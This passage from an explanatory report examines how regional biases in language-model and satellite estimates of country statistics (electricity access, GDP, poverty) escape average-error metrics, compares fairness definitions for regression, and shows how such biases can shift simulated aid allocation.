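4. The model sees the current ratings and variables of the selected places and revises its own rating. The method repeats this step, usually for two or three rounds.

The table shows the Spearman correlation with the reference values before and after the revisions, for about 2,000 places per indicator.

| Model | Infant mortality | GDP | Temperature | Rainfall |
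|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.445 → 0.747 | 0.512 → 0.653 | 0.462 → 0.622 | 0.594 → 0.694 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.704 → 0.762 | 0.565 → 0.585 | 0.310 → 0.517 | 0.564 → 0.634 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.820 → 0.834 | 0.620 → 0.644 | 0.478 → 0.563 | 0.793 → 0.813 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.870 → 0.879 | 0.522 → 0.535 | 0.806 → 0.805 | 0.769 → 0.785 |

The weakest model improved most, while Gemini 3 Flash, the newest, barely improved. Part of the improvement came from the added variables. Without them, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.705 instead of 0.747 on infant mortality. The figures may be slightly too high, because Tang and colleagues chose the number of rounds after seeing the results for the whole dataset.

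The method corrects scattered errors better than it corrects a regional bias. If a model's estimate is 10 points too high for one town and 10 points too low for the next, averaging the two removes both errors. Averaging doesn't help if the model is 10 points too low for every town in the region. Tang and colleagues prove that combining neighbours' estimates lowers the total error, but their proof assumes that the initial errors are independent and average zero, which rules out a regional bias.

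Apart from the earlier remark about China's GDP, their evidence on direction is limited to maps, and they give no signed errors. For rainfall, GPT-3.5 Turbo's revised map looks closer to the real one in Africa, South America and South-East Asia, where its first estimates were often consistently too high or too low. The bias score improved in 18 of 20 tests, but it does not measure errors. Further rounds narrowed the range of the ratings without making their order more accurate, so the method itself can add shrinkage.

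A small number of known values may help more. With 100 reference values for training, a graph neural network, which also combines information from neighbouring places, reached correlations of 0.707 for GDP and 0.910 for temperature. Without any reference values, Gemini 3 Flash with GeoGR² reached 0.535 and 0.805, although it did better than the network on infant mortality and rainfall. Known values also show whether a region's estimates are too high or too low overall, which the model's own ratings of neighbouring places cannot show.

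### Faulty reference values

A study measures a model's error against a published figure, and that figure may be wrong as well:

measured error = model's true error − error of the reference value

If the published figures for a region are 5 points too low, a model with correct estimates will seem to overestimate by 5 points. If the model has learned the faulty figures and repeats them, its measured error will be zero.

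Such faults are probably more common for poor countries. Prinsloo and Stacy (2026) report in the World Bank's *The State of Development Data* that nearly six in ten low- and middle-income economies last had a poverty survey more than five years ago. For the typical economy in this group, the latest health survey dates from 2015. Statisticians fill such gaps with modeled estimates, which can be far off. Using a 2018 survey, the World Bank projected a 2022 poverty rate of 34.8 percent for Nigeria, but the 2022 survey found a rate of 41.8 percent. A language model that answered 38 percent would have been 3.2 percentage points too high compared with the projection and 3.8 points too low compared with the survey.

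Revisions of national accounts can be larger still. When Ghana updated its methods and sources in 2010, its reported GDP rose by more than 60 percent, mostly because the old accounts had missed much of the service sector. An estimate that repeated the old figure would have been more than 37 percent too low by the new one. Before the revision, an accurate estimate would have looked more than 60 percent too high. Prinsloo and Stacy count 52 economies that still compile GDP by a manual from 1993, so further jumps are likely. If many of these economies are in one region, a model could appear biased there because of the accounts.

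Reference values from satellite maps bring a different problem, because they also shrink towards the average. Suppose a map shows 0.8 × R + 14, like the model in the electricity example. A language model with perfect estimates would seem 6 points too low for a place at 40 and 5 points too high for a place at 95. A model with the same shrinkage as the map would seem perfect.

Better reference data can prevent false conclusions about the direction of a model's errors, although they do not change its answers. Researchers can give an interval for each reference value and call an estimate too high only when it lies above the whole interval. If the interval for Nigeria's 2022 poverty rate were 34.8 to 41.8 percent, for example, they could not tell whether an answer of 38 percent was too high or too low. They can also calculate signed bias separately with each available source and state when the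 data were published, so that others can repeat the calculation after a revision. Agreement between the World Bank and the United Nations is only weak reassurance, however, if both took their figure from the same national survey.

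## Why low error does not establish fair treatment

Someone who sees that a model has a low average error may conclude that its estimates are a fair basis for decisions about countries. That reasoning has four steps:

1. The model's average error across the world is low.
2. Its error is therefore low in every region.
3. It therefore does not systematically favour any region.
4. Decisions that rely on its estimates therefore treat the regions fairly.

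Each of these conclusions can be false even when the statement before it is true.

### A low world average with a large regional error

The world MAE is an average of the regional MAEs, weighted by each region's share of the countries in the test:

world MAE = share₁ × MAE₁ + share₂ × MAE₂ + …

No term in this sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. That sets a limit on each region's error:

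regional MAE ≤ world MAE / region's share of the countries

A region with 5 percent of the countries can have a mean absolute error (MAE) up to 20 times the world figure. If the world MAE for electricity access is 2 percentage points, the region's MAE can be as high as 40 points if the model is exactly right everywhere else. For the World Bank's regions, the limit is 3.8 times the world MAE for Europe and Central Asia, 4.5 times for Sub-Saharan Africa, 36 times for South Asia and 73 times for North America.

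A model's error for one region can be large even if its errors elsewhere are ordinary. Suppose the region accounts for 5% of the estimates, the mean absolute error (MAE) for the world is 4 points, and the MAE outside the region is 3 points. The region's MAE is then (4 − 0.95 × 3) / 0.05 = 23 points.

Measured gaps have been much smaller than this. In *WorldBench*, the highest regional error was less than 1.5 times the lowest, so the world average was a tolerable guide to each region, but establishing that required measuring the error by region.

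The limit also applies only to countries in the test. A region without reference values adds nothing to the average, however poor its estimates are. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of test places affects the scores of poverty maps of Sri Lanka made from mobile phone and satellite data. They calculated what share of the poorest quarter of local divisions each map identified. The share was 4.1 percentage points higher when they picked test divisions at random than when they held out whole districts, because a random test division often has near neighbours in the training data.

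Greater accuracy also does not reliably make a model's errors more even, as earlier results showed. In another experiment, Wongso and colleagues added a second model, which estimates how likely each species is at a photo's location, to improve species identification in photos. On one dataset, this raised an older image classifier's accuracy from 60.2 to 73.5 percent, but its errors became more geographically clustered, and the corrected clustering score rose from 23.3 to 28.4. For four newer decision models, the same addition raised accuracy by at least 25 percentage points and cut the clustering scores from between 34 and 54 to about 7.

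### Equal errors in opposite directions

Even if a study reports the MAE of every region and the figures are all equal, the model can still favour one region. Model 1 did so in the earlier example by overestimating region A and underestimating region B by the same amount.

Averaging many estimates does not remove a regional bias either. Pettersson and colleagues averaged their satellite-based wealth predictions over local administrative regions in Africa, and the averages had the same shrinkage bias as the individual predictions. One of their corrections almost removed this bias. In regions with at least 100 surveyed neighbourhoods, the slope between true and corrected averages was 0.99, where 1 means no shrinkage.

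### An aid rule with a cutoff

A hypothetical aid programme shows how opposite biases can affect a decision. The programme supports every country where less than 50 percent of people have electricity. Regions A and B each have four countries, with true rates of 44, 46, 48 and 49 percent, so all eight should qualify. The model's estimates are 5 percentage points too high in region A and 5 percentage points too low in region B.

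| True value | Estimate in region A | Qualifies? | Estimate in region B | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 49 | Yes | 39 | Yes |
| 46 | 51 | No | 41 | Yes |
| 48 | 53 | No | 43 | Yes |
| 49 | 54 | No | 44 | Yes |

The MAE is 5 points in both regions, but three of region A's countries lose their aid and none of region B's do. If the programme divides $80 million equally among the countries that qualify, region A gets $16 million and region B gets $64 million. With correct figures, each would have received $40 million.

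Underestimates can also cause mistakes. A country in region B with a true value of 53 percent would get an estimate of 48 percent and wrongly qualify, leaving less money for the others.

The result also depends on how the programme selects countries. Suppose it instead supports the four countries with the lowest estimates. All four places then go to region B, although the correct choice is the two worst-supplied countries in each region. If the model instead overestimates the figures for all eight countries by 5 points, the cutoff rule treats the regions equally but wrongly excludes three eligible countries in each. The ranking rule selects the right four, because an equal shift does not change the order.

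### Three standards for numerical predictions

Machine learning researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness for models that predict numbers. These definitions usually compare groups of people, but also work for groups of countries. Three are relevant here, and they can conflict.

**Equal average signed error** requires the signed bias to be the same in every region. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to study linear regression with constraints of this kind. They derived models that minimise squared error while limiting the effect of an attribute, such as gender, on either the average prediction or the average residual (the difference between the true and predicted values). Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, call the two constraints "equal means and balanced residuals".

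If two regions have the same signed bias, the model estimates the gap between their averages correctly. But a model that is 5 points too high everywhere also has equal bias, and the cutoff rule excluded six eligible countries when applied to its estimates. For decisions with a fixed cutoff, the bias should be close to zero as well as equal across regions.

**Equal accuracy.** The average size of the error should be the same in every region. Taken literally, this allows a perverse solution. If the MAE is 2 points in one region and 10 in another, making the first region's estimates worse would satisfy the standard without helping anyone. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, avoid this by setting a ceiling, which they call bounded group loss:

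average loss in a region ≤ chosen limit, for every region

The loss can be the squared error or another measure of prediction error. If the limit were 6 points of absolute error, only the second region's estimates would have to improve. If no available model can meet the limit for a group, Agarwal and colleagues recommend collecting more data about that group or finding more informative features.

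A limit on absolute or squared error does not restrict the direction of errors. Both regions in the aid example would meet a limit of 5 points. The definition also allows a loss function that penalises overestimates more than underestimates, which would suit a programme where an overestimate deprives a country of aid.

The "equal means" constraint, a version of statistical parity, requires the average estimate to be the same in every region. Agarwal and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the share of predictions above any given value must be the same in every group.

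### Why equal predictions are wrong when countries differ

A region's average estimate is its true average plus its signed bias. Suppose average electricity access is truly 80 percent in one region and 50 percent in another. The average estimates can be equal only if the two signed biases differ by 30 points. At least one region must then have a bias of 15 points or more in either direction, and its MAE must be at least as large as that bias.

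A model could give both regions the same average estimate, 65, by lowering every estimate in the first region by 15 points and raising every estimate in the second by 15. A country in the second region with 40 percent access would then get an estimate of 55 and lose the aid meant for countries below 50 percent. The stricter standard, which requires the same share of each region to fall below the cutoff, is even less suitable. An accurate model cannot meet it if every country in one region has full access and half the countries in another are below 50 percent.

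Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probabilities of a yes/no outcome. They call a model calibrated within groups if, for example, 30 percent of the members of each group who receive a probability of 0.3 are positive cases. When this holds for every probability the model gives, each group's average probability equals its true share of positive cases. If 60 percent of the countries in one region and 20 percent in another are below the cutoff, a calibrated model's average probabilities of being below it are 0.6 and 0.2, and a model that made these averages equal would no longer be calibrated.

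*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that, for the same reason, forcing even a perfect predictor to satisfy statistical parity makes it less useful when groups differ. Statistical parity suits questions such as the morality of residents, where Manvi and colleagues regard any regional difference in ratings as bias, but not infant mortality or income.

*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) argues that if historical mistreatment explains why groups differ, their current rates may not be the best guide for classifying them, and parity may come closer to fairness. This is a reason to change who receives a benefit, but not to misstate a country's statistics. If colonial rule left a region with few power lines, a donor might give it extra money. Raising the estimate of the region's electricity access to the world average would hide the deprivation and could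 reduce its aid.

### Countries with the same need in different regions

Equal signed errors and equal accuracy are better standards, but a model can meet both and still treat two similar countries differently. Suppose it pulls each estimate towards the average of the country's own region:

estimate = 0.8 × true value + 0.2 × regional average

The errors within each region cancel, so the signed bias is zero in both. If the true values are equally spread out in the two regions, the MAE is also the same. But suppose two countries both have 48 percent access. The one in a region that averages 80 percent gets an estimate of 54.4 percent, and the one in a region that averages 50 percent gets an estimate of 48.4 percent. Only the country in the poorer region qualifies for aid, although both have the same need.

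Algama and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sri Lanka, where prediction errors were 10.8 percent higher in divisions whose wealth differed markedly from that of their neighbours. The association was stronger for models that used only satellite and other map data. This would be consistent with smoothing across neighbouring areas, but the researchers did not confirm the cause.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a related conflict among three conditions for scores that predict yes/no outcomes. The first is calibration within groups. The other two require that positive cases receive the same average score in both groups, and that negative cases do too. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of positive cases. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

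A weakness of relying on signed bias is that positive and negative errors cancel, as Model 2's did. Suppose the errors in the aid example are +5, −5, +5 and −5 in region A and −5, +5, −5 and +5 in region B. Both regions then have a signed bias of zero, but three of the eight eligible countries lose their aid.

Berk and colleagues separate the two problems by comparing predictions for members of different groups who have similar true values. Their group penalty averages the differences between the predictions and then squares the average, so opposite differences cancel. Their individual penalty squares each difference before averaging. In a simplified version that compares only countries with the same true value, the scattered errors produce differences of +10, −10, +10 and −10, so the group penalty is 0 and the individual penalty is 100. With the original errors, every difference is +10 and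 both penalties are 100.

Neither penalty is enough by itself. Berk and colleagues note that a model making the same prediction for everyone has a penalty of zero. If it answered 60 percent for all eight countries, it would look perfectly fair, but none of them would get aid. A useful test therefore reports accuracy, signed bias and the treatment of similar countries together.

### Measured effects on simulated aid

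No study appears to have measured how language models' errors in country statistics change the distribution of real aid. The closest evidence concerns models that predict poverty from satellite images. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock simulated aid programmes in ten countries. They trained a regression on three quarters of the areas in each country, predicted the wealth of the rest and assigned aid to the fifth predicted to be poorest. They compared these areas with the ones they would have chosen using survey data, and repeated the simulation with 100 random splits.

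The table shows what share of the selected areas were rural. The last column shows whether the predictions ranked rural areas too high or too low by wealth on average.

| Country | Rural share, survey data | Rural share, satellite predictions | Difference, points | Average wealth rank of rural areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 | Too high |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 | No clear error |
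| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 | Too high |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 | No clear error |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 | Too high |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 | Too high |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 | Too low |
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 | Too high |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 | Too low |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 | Too low |

Rural areas received too little aid in eight countries and too much in two. The differences were small relative to the rural shares, but in Peru the difference nearly tripled the urban share, from 2.6 to 7.6 percent.

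Average errors did not reliably predict which areas would lose aid. The satellite models overestimated rural wealth in all ten countries, which should have reduced aid to rural areas everywhere, yet these areas gained aid in the Philippines and the United States. Average errors in rank were a better predictor but failed for Nigeria, where rural areas were ranked as poorer than they were on average and still lost aid. Only errors that move an area across the cutoff for aid affect the selection, and the average error across all areas can differ from the average near the cutoff.

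Aiken and colleagues also compared the satellite predictions with the true wealth figures plus random noise, choosing the amount of noise so that both sets of estimates had the same mean squared error. Despite the equal error, rural areas in the Philippines and the United States received too much aid under the satellite predictions and too little under the noisy figures.

The researchers suggest two causes. Shrinkage makes rural areas look richer and cities look poorer, which reduces rural aid. But the models also treat built-up areas as a sign of wealth, so they can miss poor people in cities, which has the opposite effect. The second cause seems to dominate in the Philippines and the United States, where the link between wealth and urban location is weaker than in most of the other countries.

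A correct rural share would not mean that the right areas received aid. The nationwide programmes selected only 54 to 71 percent of the poorest fifth of areas, so 29 to 46 percent of the areas they selected were not in that fifth. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues' best model found 83 percent of the poorest quarter of divisions, compared with 45 percent for a ranking by night-time lights.

The simulations show that allocation can be unfair even when average error is low, with realistic estimates as well as invented ones. They do not show how large the effects of a language model's errors would be, because satellite models learn from survey data and compare places within one country, whereas language models make estimates for different countries from text.

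### When low error does protect a region

Low error in every region does limit bias, because a region's signed bias cannot be larger in size than its MAE. If the MAE is at most 1 point in each of two regions, the estimated gap between them is wrong by at most 2 points. That is accurate enough for many purposes, even without knowing the direction of the errors.

Low error also limits how many countries can be placed on the wrong side of a cutoff. Suppose a region has 40 countries and an MAE of 1 point, and no country is within 5 points of the cutoff. The absolute errors add up to 40 points. An estimate must be off by at least 5 points to misclassify a country, so this can happen to at most eight countries, whatever the direction of the errors.

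Both guarantees hold only if error is measured for each region, rather than as a world average, and is small compared with the differences that matter to the decision. The models in *WorldBench* had errors far too large to meet that condition, even in North America, where their error was lowest. Nobody has published the figures needed to check whether current models meet it.

A lean can also be harmless if every country is far from the cutoff. In the aid example, an overestimate of 5 points would change nothing if region A's true values were 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. This defence works only for one decision with a known cutoff, because cutoffs can differ between users and change with budgets. According to *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025. The United Nations appeal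 for 2026 counts 239 million people in need and aims to help 135 million, but its most urgent plan covers only 87 million. A country that easily qualifies for the larger programme may be close to the cutoff for the smaller one.

Some decisions have no cutoff, such as when a donor distributes money in proportion to the estimated share of people without electricity. Every error then changes the amounts. If a model overestimates access to electricity by 5 percentage points, the estimated share without it falls by about 6 percent in a country with 20 percent access, from 80 to 75 percent. In a country with 90 percent access, it falls by half, from 10 to 5 percent.

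Where a cutoff exists, users can check the places near it more carefully. *Beyond Point Predictions* develops methods that account for uncertainty when using satellite poverty maps to decide which areas fall below a poverty line. It reports that these methods can support reliable targeting at a much lower cost than surveys alone. Similarly, an aid agency could accept a language model's estimate for a country when the whole plausible range lies on one side of the cutoff, and look up or collect better data otherwise.

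### Who decides, and by what rule

Even perfect statistics would not settle whether a decision is fair, because someone has to choose what counts as need. Algama and colleagues mapped predictions of an index of household assets and living conditions. They also compared the index with an official estimate of consumption poverty, and found that the 25 poorest districts on the index included only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption. A programme for people with low consumption that chose 25 districts by this index would therefore miss eight of the 25 it should reach, even if a model predicted the index perfectly.

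Changing the decision rule can also correct a bias without changing any estimates. Aiken and colleagues set separate cutoffs for urban and rural areas, based on how many areas of each type were poor in the training data. This brought the rural share of aid close to the correct figure in all ten countries. Like the recalibration described earlier, the method depended on knowing which areas were urban. It controls only how much aid each group gets, not whether the right areas within the group get it.

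A language model can favour a region in its decisions without estimating any statistic. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paper, dataset or CV with only one of two researchers. The researchers came from 2,560 pairs of countries, one in the Global North and one in the Global South. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the researcher from the South, mainly when the Southern country was poorer. Two small open models, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the researcher from the North regardless of income. More accurate income figures would not show which preference is fair, because the models differ in whether they prioritise need.

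The form of the question can also affect whether a bias appears. In a pilot test that presented one request at a time, all five of these models approved every request, so their preferences appeared only when they had to choose between requests. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) found that the form can reverse a bias. Fourteen models assessed appeals for financial help that varied in the race and gender of the person asking. The models favoured minorities when rating appeals one by one, but penalised some of these groups when ranking appeals side by side. The biases were small overall and concerned race and gender, not countries.

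Errors in the statistics still matter. An official who applies a sound rule to figures that are 5 points too high for one region will exclude countries that should qualify. But checking the estimates is only part of checking the decision. Agarwal and colleagues add that in some settings the fairest choice may be not to use a technological solution at all.
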